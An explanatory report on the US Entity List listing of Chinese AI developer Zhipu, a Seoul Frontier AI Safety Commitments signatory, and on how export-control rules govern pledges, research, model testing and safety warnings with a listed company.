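# The US Entity List, Chinese AI developers and international safety engagement

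## The Entity List and the Seoul safety commitments

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals to which exporters may not send certain goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains it. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises about severe AI risks, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, was one of the sixteen. On 15 January 2025, the US government announced that it was adding Zhipu to the Entity List.

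When the commitments were published, the British hosts emphasized that companies from both the United States and China had made them. Since the listing, American exporters have been allowed to supply very little to the only Chinese company in the group. How far that damages cooperation on AI safety depends a good deal on how the Entity List and the commitments work, and neither has any provision for the other.

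### How a name gets onto the Entity List

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The US uses the list regularly, and not only against Chinese firms. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others over fears about the diversion of AI chips, as Pereira reported in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (2026).

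The legal test is in BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which items need a licence, for whom and for what use. The government must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Because risk alone is enough, the organisation need not have broken US export law or handled an American product. It can also meet the test through circumstances outside its control, for instance if its own government keeps American inspectors from checking where exported goods ended up. The regulation gives a non-exhaustive list of five examples of conduct that meets the test, including supporting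 terrorism, supplying conventional weapons and obstructing such inspections. None of the five concerns how safely a company develops its technology.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member may propose a change to the list, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove or change one. If each department has one vote, adding a company takes three votes, and any single department can block its removal.

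A department can appeal that veto to two higher interdepartmental bodies, neither of which requires unanimity, and finally to the President. Removing a company over one department's objection therefore requires another department willing to appeal, and it is not obvious which one would do so for a Chinese AI developer. When the committee votes to add a company, BIS may publish its name, but exporters face the restriction only after publication. This matters for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, because officials approved its listing and then held it back.

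A listed organisation may apply in writing for removal and must give reasons and supporting documents. The licence requirement stays in force while the committee considers the request. BIS may remove an organisation that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or one that no longer poses a significant risk. The EAR allow no appeal against a refusal.

In the same Federal Register (2025) notice that added Zhipu, the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. Its stated purpose was to reduce barriers to energy cooperation with India, including joint research and development. The US government thus treats a listing as an obstacle to scientific cooperation, and it will lift one for the sake of a relationship it values. In principle, a department could make the same case for cooperation on AI risk. But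 the other departments would all have to agree, and nothing in the criteria gives a company credit for signing a safety pledge or keeping one.

On paper, a listing has a narrow effect. It requires suppliers to get a licence for items "subject to the EAR", meaning items covered by the US export rules, which exclude published information and some research results. The scope varies by entry. Zhipu's is broad. Suppliers need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. BIS's *Entity List* overview notes that such an entry requires a licence even for ordinary products that a supplier could otherwise ship freely to the same country. Suppliers are responsible for complying and risk civil or criminal penalties if they don't. Other dealings with a listed organisation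 remain legal, although BIS considers any transaction with one a "Red Flag" and recommends caution.

A listing also applies only to the organisations it names, which in Zhipu's case are ten related companies. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, would extend listings to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS has suspended that rule, most recently until 10 January 2027 through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

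People often confuse the Entity List with two other American lists. The Treasury's main financial sanctions list is much stricter. It freezes the assets of those listed and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with them. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is less strict than the Entity List. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), it imposes no sanctions or export ban by itself, but since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department may not buy from listed companies.

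The lists overlap only loosely. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime all appear in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Zhipu does not, even though the stated reason for its Entity List entry is that it advances China's military modernisation. Its absence doesn't clear it of military ties, because the Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Alibaba and Baidu both rejected the designation, and Alibaba threatened to sue, according to Taipei Times' *Alibaba, Baidu help Chinese military, Pentagon says* (2026). Companies evidently mind being on such a list even when it has few immediate legal consequences.

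### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the Seoul summit, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the sixteen companies that signed the safety commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. On the summit's last day, 27 nations and the European Union agreed a ministerial statement on shared risk thresholds, but China's government did not join them, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments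 in international governance of frontier AI*.

Zhipu develops the GLM family of language models and is known abroad as Z.ai. Its main legal entity, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, has an office in the city's Haidian district. In a statement included in the British announcement, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called ensuring AI safety a crucial responsibility and spoke of aligning AI systems with human values. His statement was general, much like those of other executives that day, but the text the company agreed to is more specific.

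AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces that text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories commit to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also commit to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They are to explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them. If no mitigation is good enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment in these methods, internal responsibility and resources, public transparency, and outsiders' role in checking the company's work.

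To show that it had done all this, each company was to publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and procedures before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies of this kind before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Zhipu's listing took effect on 16 January 2025, less than four weeks before the deadline.

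Two definitions in the commitments limit what a Chinese signatory took on. The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and they apply only to such models, so a developer some months behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to report. They also define a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Companies are to take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, and to share with such actors the details that are too sensitive to publish. The text does not oblige Zhipu to show anything confidential to an American or British agency, and the company could in principle meet all eight paragraphs without contacting one.

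The text describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no inspector, penalty or procedure for expelling a company that fails to meet them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the British announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany them. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

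Events after the deadline bear Bengio out. By late 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a frontier safety policy, according to a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracker showed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none. It is hard to attribute Zhipu's lack of a policy to its listing, because the other three, each from a different country, were under no comparable pressure from Washington. No company lost its place among the signatories for missing the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows an update to add further organisations on 7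 February 2025, three weeks after Zhipu's listing, and the later signatories include Chinese companies.

### Five kinds of safety engagement

A pledge is one of at least five ways a Chinese developer can engage with people abroad on AI risk. These forms of engagement differ in what has to cross a border for them to work.

| Kind of engagement | What happens | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
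| Pledges | A company publicly promises to follow certain safety practices | A signature, later published documents |
| Dialogues | Researchers, executives or officials from several countries meet to discuss AI risk | Conversation, sometimes a joint statement |
| Joint research | People at institutions in different countries work on the same safety problem | Ideas and drafts, often data and code |
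| Model testing | An outside body probes a developer's model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Access to the model, test methods, results |
| Incident warnings | A developer or government alerts others to a failure, an attack or a new vulnerability | Technical detail, often confidential and urgent |

Signatories to the Seoul text pledge to have both their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for severe threats, to "work toward information sharing", and to encourage third parties to find and report flaws. The text does not specify who the outsiders should be or which country they should come from.

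These differences matter because the Entity List governs the movement of goods, software and technology, and signing a pledge involves none of these. A testing project may well involve software that the recipient could not otherwise get, and a useful warning about a vulnerability may contain unpublished technical detail. If people followed the law exactly, a listing should therefore affect pledges least and the technical work lower down the table most. But a university or company that reads "Red Flag" may decide that even a legal conversation is not worth the lawyer's time or the risk to its reputation. Such over-compliance, or cutting off contact that the law allows, could affect dialogues as much as anything else.

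A listing may reduce contact, because meetings, papers, tests and warnings stop or never start when one party is on the list. It may also weaken the reason to sign a safety pledge. A company may sign partly in the hope of goodwill from foreign governments and customers, and it may expect less goodwill after seeing the US government list a signatory. Either effect can occur without the other. A listed developer could lose most of its American contacts and still want to sign pledges, perhaps more than before, to reassure buyers elsewhere, while an unlisted developer could keep all its contacts but conclude from Zhipu's experience that signing offers no protection.

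## The listing of Zhipu in January 2025

BIS filed the rule that put Zhipu on the Entity List on 15 January 2025, almost eight months after the Seoul summit and five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule took effect the next day. Bloomberg (2025) described the listing as a last-minute measure by the outgoing administration, which was also tightening restrictions on AI chip exports.

Zhipu was then one of about half a dozen Chinese start-ups with a serious chance of building a rival to ChatGPT. It had grown out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its backers included Tencent and Alibaba. Bloomberg reported that it was worth close to $3 billion and had raised about $410 million the month before. Washington singled it out among China's leading language-model start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *US targets China's answer to OpenAI with trade blacklisting*, which summarised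 Financial Times reporting.

### What the rule did

The Federal Register notice covers Zhipu's main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related companies, five also in Beijing and the others in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. All ten face the same broad licence requirement and presumption of denial. Suppliers also lost most licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain items without applying for a licence. Goods already on their way on 16 January could still be delivered until 18 February. BIS issued the final rule without inviting comments, as US export law allows, so Zhipu had no formal opportunity to contest it in advance.

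At least one early account overstated the restrictions. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter post from just after the announcement, reported that BIS had given Zhipu a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology. Zhipu's entries don't have that footnote. BIS used it that day in a separate rule (Federal Register, 2025) covering the Chinese computing company Sophgo and others that BIS accused of helping to develop advanced chips for weapons and surveillance. BIS made no such accusation against Zhipu. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the two rules together added 25 Chinese organisations to the list.

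Huang Minlie, an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua, founded one of the nine related companies, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, in late 2021, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023). Zhipu invested in two of Lingxin's early funding rounds and reportedly bought the whole company in 2023. Lingxin's address on the Entity List is three floors below Zhipu's. Lingxin developed its language model, Echo, with Tsinghua's CoAI Lab to offer users empathy and companionship.

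If that lab also studied model safety, the listing would have come very close to a group of safety researchers. TechNode gives Huang's main fields as natural language processing, dialogue systems, text generation and sentiment analysis, and does not mention safety. BIS listed the company, not the professor or his laboratory, so exporters can deal with the laboratory as before, provided nothing passes through it to Zhipu.

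### The reason BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same reason for listing all ten companies, including the maker of the companionship model. It wrote that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", and drew the legal conclusion that this is contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. BIS named no military customer, contract, product or research project. It did not accuse Zhipu of breaking export law or of trying to obtain American goods for the military. BIS's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), repeats the charge almost word for word and adds no facts.

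BIS can be much more specific than this. Ten days earlier, in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), it said that one Chinese company, Chengdu RML Technology, supplied the country's military with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. In the same rule, it accused a group of seven laboratories and companies of acquiring or trying to acquire American items for military modernisation, and of ties to activities such as hypersonic weapons development. Even in the rule that listed Zhipu, BIS was more specific about the one company unrelated to Zhipu, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which it said was helping to develop lithography technology, used to print circuits onto chips, for China's advanced chip factories.

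The government may have had more evidence than its brief explanation shows. The committee needs specific facts to list a company, but BIS does not have to publish them, and some may be classified, so nobody outside the government can judge how strong the case against Zhipu was. Other agencies' explanations can be just as brief. When the Department of Defense put Tencent on its June 2026 list of Chinese military companies, it said publicly only that Tencent is indirectly affiliated with China's military.

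It is also unclear what conduct BIS had in mind. BIS may have meant that Zhipu worked directly with the military, or that its civilian research helps the military because the armed forces can adopt whatever Chinese developers produce. A company could avoid or end direct military work, but the broader charge would apply to almost any capable Chinese AI developer, and signing or keeping a safety pledge would not answer it.

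### Outside evidence on military and state ties

Research published since the listing gives some support to the broader charge, but much less to the idea that Zhipu worked directly for the military. The most relevant finding is in *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future published five months after the listing. Haver's team reviewed military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications and procurement records, and concluded that China's military and defence industry had "very likely" used Zhipu's models, among others, to build tools for intelligence work.

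That finding is weaker evidence against Zhipu than it may seem. Haver's list of models that the military very likely used also includes models from Tsinghua, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the American companies Meta and OpenAI. In one case, military researchers and colleagues at two civilian universities built a specialised intelligence model on Meta's Llama. They did not need Meta's help, because Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Zhipu has released many of its models in the same way. By the time of the listing it had published more than 50, with over 30 million downloads worldwide, according to Yicai's Zhang. The military could have used Zhipu's models without Zhipu selling it anything or knowing about it.

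Procurement records are a better place to look for a direct relationship. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, written in April 2026 by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They found requests for models from "DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek, and others". The others may include Zhipu, but the article mentions Zhipu by name only as a company that reportedly trains its models on Huawei's chips. The article argues that China's most capable models come from commercial developers and the military adopts them, so anything that speeds up the developers also helps the military. That argument is closer to the broader charge. McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents do not support comprehensive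 claims about what the military uses.

Zhipu was also not among the companies that nine Republican committee and subcommittee chairs in Congress urged the Pentagon to add to its list of Chinese military companies in December 2025. Under the heading of large AI model developers, Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025) proposed only DeepSeek, citing a State Department official who had counted more than 150 military and defence-industry procurement records mentioning it. The lawmakers would have had good reason to name Zhipu too if they had similar evidence about it. But they may have left it out because the Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States.

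Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state are better documented than any military work. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* (June 2025) described the progress of Zhipu, a competitor, in selling AI to foreign governments. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI* (2025) summarised the main allegations. OpenAI described Zhipu as backed by the Chinese Communist Party and said that it supplied AI systems, some on hardware provided with Huawei, to governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. In OpenAI's view, the aim was to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European rivals did.

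OpenAI was not a neutral observer, since it was also seeking government partners through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Its account came after the listing, so it doesn't show what the committee knew in January. A partnership with Huawei, which was already on the Entity List, would probably worry American officials, but selling AI systems to the Kenyan government is quite different from modernising the Chinese military. The public evidence makes it plausible that Zhipu acted against American interests, but the claim that it helped modernise the Chinese military remains unproven.

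### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu responded on WeChat late that night, Beijing time. It strongly opposed the decision, which it said lacked a factual basis. It also said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had mastered all the core technology for large models itself. To support this, the statement went through Zhipu's releases since 2020, when it began work on the GLM models. It did not mention the military or respond to the accusation in any detail.

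In its statement, as translated by Geopolitechs, Zhipu promised to keep participating in "the global AI arena" while adhering to "the highest safety standards" and to principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. The Chinese original uses the ordinary word for competition where the translation has "arena", and Geopolitechs' own headline translates it that way. So Zhipu was promising to keep competing abroad, and to do so safely. It did not offer to cooperate with anyone or mention the Seoul commitments, although they would have been an obvious thing to cite in its defence.

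Zhipu's claim about its business was partly meant to reassure, since the company had raised a large sum of money only weeks before, but it had some basis. Earlier US export bans already limited Zhipu's access to the most advanced chips from Nvidia and other US makers, as Bloomberg pointed out. The listing therefore took away less than it would have from a company that could still buy those chips freely.

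### First predictions about cooperation

Most of the early coverage dealt with trade and technology. The regulatory news service MLex made the clearest forecast about cooperation in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), published on 17 January. MLex saw the listing as a sign that Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government had a "double-edged effect" and expected it to affect business confidence and international cooperation. It did not single out cooperation on safety, but the forecast is still relevant to safety work because lost confidence can deter a foreign university or company even where the law permits contact.

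The same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that a separate set of Chinese AI Safety Commitments closely resembled the Seoul text, with similar promises by companies to attack their own models to find severe threats and to be transparent. Carnegie suggested that if more Chinese companies followed Zhipu and signed the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February, this could help lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus and, through it, informal international rules. Zhipu was the existing example of what signing involved for a Chinese company, and the US government added it to the Entity List less than a month before the summit.

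Some people in China saw the listing differently. A WeChat commentator quoted by Geopolitechs thought the United States had acted because it feared Chinese competition, and concluded that China needed technology under its own control. The commentator wrote that if Huawei could manage under American restrictions, so could Zhipu. Anyone who shares this view will not expect a safety pledge to have made a difference, since they think the United States listed Zhipu for being a capable competitor.

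### The Indian removals

In the same rule, BIS removed three Indian organisations: Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. They had been part of an entry dating from November 1998. Exporters had needed a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, whatever it was for, but since the removals have needed one only for the nuclear uses that the EAR restrict separately. BIS expected the removals to encourage joint energy research and help the United States and India secure critical minerals, and it referred to a commitment between their leaders. In the same notice, BIS acknowledged that India has openly tested nuclear weapons and says it possesses them.

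BIS removed only part of India's nuclear programme from the list. It kept reactors outside international safeguards, plants that reprocess or enrich nuclear fuel, and facilities that produce heavy water. Licences to export to these sites are still easier to get than licences to export to Zhipu. BIS reviews applications to send the sites controlled items case by case, and it presumes approval for ordinary goods that are not on its control list.

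The committee can evidently separate research organisations from the facilities that worry it, and it can adjust its licensing policy to allow some exchange. It could have done something similar for Zhipu, such as promising case-by-case review of software for safety testing, but there is no public indication that any department proposed this. India is a strategic partner, and the US government had already decided that it wanted closer nuclear cooperation. It had made no comparable decision to work with Chinese developers on AI risk.

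### Whether the Seoul signature counted

There is no public sign that officials considered Zhipu's signature. Neither the rule nor the press release mentions the Seoul summit, the commitments or AI safety. Officials may well have known about the pledge, which was public and which Geopolitechs mentioned in its post about the listing. The lack of any official mention does not show that they were unaware of it, because a one-sentence reason leaves no room for points in a company's favour and the committee does not publish its discussions.

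Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, called the Entity List a tool to "shape behavior". He said that day's additions showed that supporting China's military modernisation has consequences, while the removals showed that there are incentives for working with the United States on shared goals. Zhipu had joined nine American companies in a pledge that two American allies had organised, which was arguably a modest step in the direction Estevez wanted.

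His theory also requires a listed company to know which behaviour it should change. The US government removed the Indian organisations from the list after a formal review and published an explanation of what it hoped to gain. The only conduct BIS identified in Zhipu's case was developing and integrating advanced AI research, which is the company's entire business. BIS published nothing about what Zhipu could stop doing, or what assurances it could give, to have the restrictions lifted.

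## What a listing forbids and permits in safety work

BIS offered Zhipu no obvious way to earn its removal from the list, so anyone who wants to work with the company on safety has to do so under the listing. The law leaves some room for this. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, people may carry out a transaction without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. BIS's guidance on the list doesn't mention AI safety, so whether several kinds of safety work need a licence depends on the general rules, which are unclear in a few cases.

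### When a contact needs a licence

A contact needs a licence only if something passes to the listed organisation, the EAR cover it, and the organisation is a party to the transaction. If all three are true, the remaining question is whether BIS would grant a licence.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which defines what the rules cover, counts sending a file abroad as an export. People can also "release" technology by letting a foreigner inspect it, or by talking or writing about it. Even at a meeting in the United States, sharing such technology with a foreign national can count as an export.

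Most of what people say to each other is not technology in the legal sense. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the EAR's definition of technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation or a blueprint. Information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. An opinion about which AI risks are intolerable falls outside it because it isn't necessary for building or running anything, but unpublished instructions for training a model to refuse dangerous requests probably meet the definition.

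The EAR cover all items in the United States, American items abroad, and foreign products that contain enough controlled American content. They do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

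Whether these rules apply depends mostly on the item, not on the sender's nationality. The EAR generally do not stop a British researcher from sending Zhipu a test developed in London without American technology. If the same researcher forwards an unpublished test from a colleague in California, they need a licence, just as the colleague would.

A listed organisation is a party to a transaction if it is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end-user. According to BIS, employees of a listed organisation fall under the same licence requirement as their employer, so writing to a Zhipu engineer's private address does not avoid the requirement. An unlisted sister company is not automatically covered while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, but anyone who uses one as a front to reach the listed company is likely breaking the law.

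The presumption of denial makes a licence for Zhipu unlikely. An exporter who is unsure whether a transaction needs a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but this is of limited help. Under BIS's rules, nobody may rely on such an opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR, which is often what is in doubt for safety information.

The table applies these rules to eight kinds of contact with Zhipu, assuming that the other party is an American company or researcher.

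| Contact | Is a licence needed? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the same pledge | No | Settled |
| Speaking at the same public conference | No, for what speakers present openly | Settled |
| Closed meeting without technical documents | No, if people keep to policy and published work | Depends on what they say |
| Co-writing a paper meant for publication | Usually not | Settled for the results, less so for tools and data |
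| Sending an unpublished test method or red-team report | Usually | Unclear for bare results |
| Giving Zhipu access to a US model | Yes for a copy of an unpublished model | Disputed for remote use |
| Testing Zhipu's open-weight model in the United States | No | Settled, until results go back to Zhipu |
| Warning Zhipu of a dangerous flaw | Probably not for a bare alert, possibly for the details | No specific guidance |

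### Pledges, conferences and closed meetings

When Zhipu and an American company sign the same pledge, neither sends the other anything. Each makes its promise to the public and to the governments hosting the summit. If companies exchange drafts beforehand, the drafts contain policy language, which nobody needs to build or operate a model. The safety frameworks that signatories later publish are open to anyone, so Zhipu may copy another company's thresholds and procedures.

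To carry out the pledge, an American signatory can share information and arrange outside testing with other American signatories, but it may need a licence to do some of this work with Zhipu.

The exclusion for published information explicitly covers public conferences. BIS treats information as published when it is distributed without limits at a conference or seminar that is generally accessible to the interested public. The exclusion also covers papers that researchers submit to the organisers of open conferences in the hope of presenting them. An American researcher can therefore present a new method for testing models with Zhipu's engineers in the audience, and can attend their presentations.

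IEEE, the international engineering association, has applied the same rule to its own members. It tells staff of listed organisations that they may take part in its technical groups when the meetings are open to any interested party, even if participants must meet membership criteria. The advice also covers work on technical standards, which has a separate exemption under the EAR. The exclusion doesn't cover everything said at the venue, though, because a speaker who stays behind to explain an unpublished technique to a Zhipu engineer is no longer distributing it to the public.

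A closed meeting has no such protection, even if no one brings technical documents, because speech can release technology too. Participants can still discuss which capabilities would be too dangerous to deploy, how a company should organise its safety staff or what governments ought to require, since none of this is technology. They can also discuss anything already published, in full technical detail.

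The legal risk arises when a conversation moves from whether companies should test models for the ability to help with biological weapons to how one company draws out that ability in its model. If the technique is unpublished and came from the United States, an American participant who explains it to Zhipu may be making an export. Organisers can reduce this risk without much work by agreeing on an agenda and briefing participants. But an American company's lawyers cannot know in advance what its engineers will say, so they may prefer that the engineers not attend.

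### Papers, test methods and red-team reports

Although joint research is one of the more technical kinds of engagement, it has relatively strong legal protection. BIS says that when a collaboration with a listed university stays within fundamental research, the resulting software and technology are not subject to the Entity List's requirements. Zhipu is a company, but the regulation's definition of fundamental research doesn't depend on who employs the researchers. A paper by authors at Zhipu and an American university should therefore qualify if they are free to publish all of it.

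Co-authors can also exchange drafts. The regulation counts a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when someone sends it to a foreign co-author, editor or reviewer intending to make it public if it is accepted. A worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already stated that researchers needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal for review.

The protection for fundamental research covers a project's results, but BIS warns that its input data may still be subject to the EAR. If an American co-author gives Zhipu a private set of test questions or an in-house testing program for the experiments, sharing that material needs its own justification. The authors can usually provide one by planning to release the material with the paper.

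The rules may also complicate safety research, because researchers who find a way to make a model produce dangerous instructions often leave the most harmful details out of their paper. Under BIS's rules, once researchers or their employer decide to keep technology or software from a project restricted, it becomes subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within the regulations' scope. Read literally, this means American researchers could publish a paper jointly with Zhipu but would need a licence to send Zhipu the details they had withheld. BIS's guidance doesn't address withholding for safety reasons, so this is an inference from the text of the rules.

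A test method or red-team report that nobody intends to publish has neither protection. (A red-team report describes how testers attacked a model and what they got it to do.) Test software written in the United States is plainly subject to the EAR, and a detailed method probably counts as technology for developing or using a model. Zhipu would be the end-user, so the sender would need a licence and would probably not get one. The report may be about Zhipu's own model, but the EAR cover the American testers' work whatever its subject.

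A report that gives only results is harder to classify. From the sentence "The model answered 40 of our 100 dangerous questions", Zhipu would learn that it has a problem but not how to build, run or repair anything, so the sentence is arguably outside the definition of technology. The questions themselves, an explanation of why the safeguards failed and advice on retraining the model are progressively closer to that definition. They are also progressively more useful to Zhipu's safety staff, so the parts of a report that are easiest to send are the least likely to fix the problem.

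Publishing the method removes the obstacle. An American group can put its tests online for anyone to use, including Zhipu, even if reaching Zhipu is part of its reason for publishing. This works well for routine tests but badly for those that lose their value once developers can train their models to pass them.

### Access to models in both directions

Giving Zhipu a copy of an unpublished American model would be an export of software or technology and would need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November BIS removed the control-list category for AI model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Sending unpublished weights to Zhipu still requires a licence, because Zhipu's entry also covers items that are on no control list. Zhipu may download an American open-weight model if the developer released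 it without restrictions on passing it on, because the model is then published. Model licence terms that limit redistribution would weaken the argument that it is published.

Safety work more often requires using a model remotely. Zhipu's researchers, for example, might want to ask an American model and their own the same questions and compare the answers. The American model would stay on its owner's computers, and the researchers would receive only its text. Whether this counts as an export is the most disputed legal question about such contact, and a confrontation between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 made the answer more uncertain.

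On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to both models and access, and Just Security noted that no export controls had previously applied to access to these models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order raised legal questions about whether the government can decide who uses an AI system. The department later lifted the requirement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so the order doesn't settle the general question.

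The department's need for a special order doesn't show that remote use had been lawful for Zhipu until then. Most of Anthropic's foreign customers are on no list and could receive a good deal of ordinary software without a licence, so restricting them would have taken a special order even if remote use had always been an export. Whether remote use counts as an export matters much more for a company whose entry covers every item subject to the EAR.

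The rules on software keys add to the doubt. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled the key that unlocks a program in the same way as the program itself, even if the user was added to the Entity List after first receiving the program. It is unclear whether this rule covers the credentials for a hosted model. An official could argue that the credentials are such a key. An AI company's lawyer could reply that the rule extends an existing restriction on exporting a program, and that nobody exports the program when a model is hosted.

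The November rule also restricts remote access indirectly. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using remote computing to get around chip controls. It targets large-scale computing rather than a safety researcher's few hundred questions. Still, it shows that the government now thinks export law should cover remote use, and a cautious company will notice the shift.

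Testing Zhipu's models is much simpler than letting Zhipu test American ones. Anyone in the United States can download an open-weight GLM model, attack its safeguards and publish the results. An American tester could also pay to use a Zhipu model hosted in China. BIS has no authority over imports, a listing doesn't prohibit purchases from the listed company, and the EAR don't forbid bank transfers to it unless they are connected with an unlawful export. But questions sent to Zhipu's servers leave the country, so a tester with confidential attacks would do better to run the model in the United States.

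Such a one-sided arrangement can still improve safety. Outside testers learn what Zhipu's model can do, and Zhipu can read what they publish. But the testers can't privately discuss an unpublished method with the people best placed to explain the model's behaviour, and they can't access versions Zhipu hasn't released.

### Warning Zhipu of a dangerous flaw

Suppose an American company discovers that a simple trick makes Zhipu's latest model give reliable instructions for producing a nerve agent, and it wants to tell Zhipu before anyone else finds out. The BIS regulation that lists what is not subject to the EAR includes patents, university teaching and sheet music, but it has no exclusion for safety warnings.

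An alert without technical details is probably lawful anyway. Telling Zhipu that its model gives out nerve-agent instructions, and recommending that it suspend the service, would do little to help it build or run a model. Zhipu's engineers would then ask how to reproduce the failure. The prompts and an explanation of the weakness might count as information necessary for repairing or developing the model, and advice on a fix almost certainly would. BIS could also conclude that a few prompts are not technology at all, but it hasn't said so in its Entity List guidance.

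Publishing the details would make them lawful to share, but it is the wrong remedy here because it would inform attackers at the same time as Zhipu. If the model is open-weight, Zhipu can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a private warning would be most valuable before release, when an outsider is least likely to have had access to the model. Asking BIS for permission would take time, and the presumption of denial would still apply.

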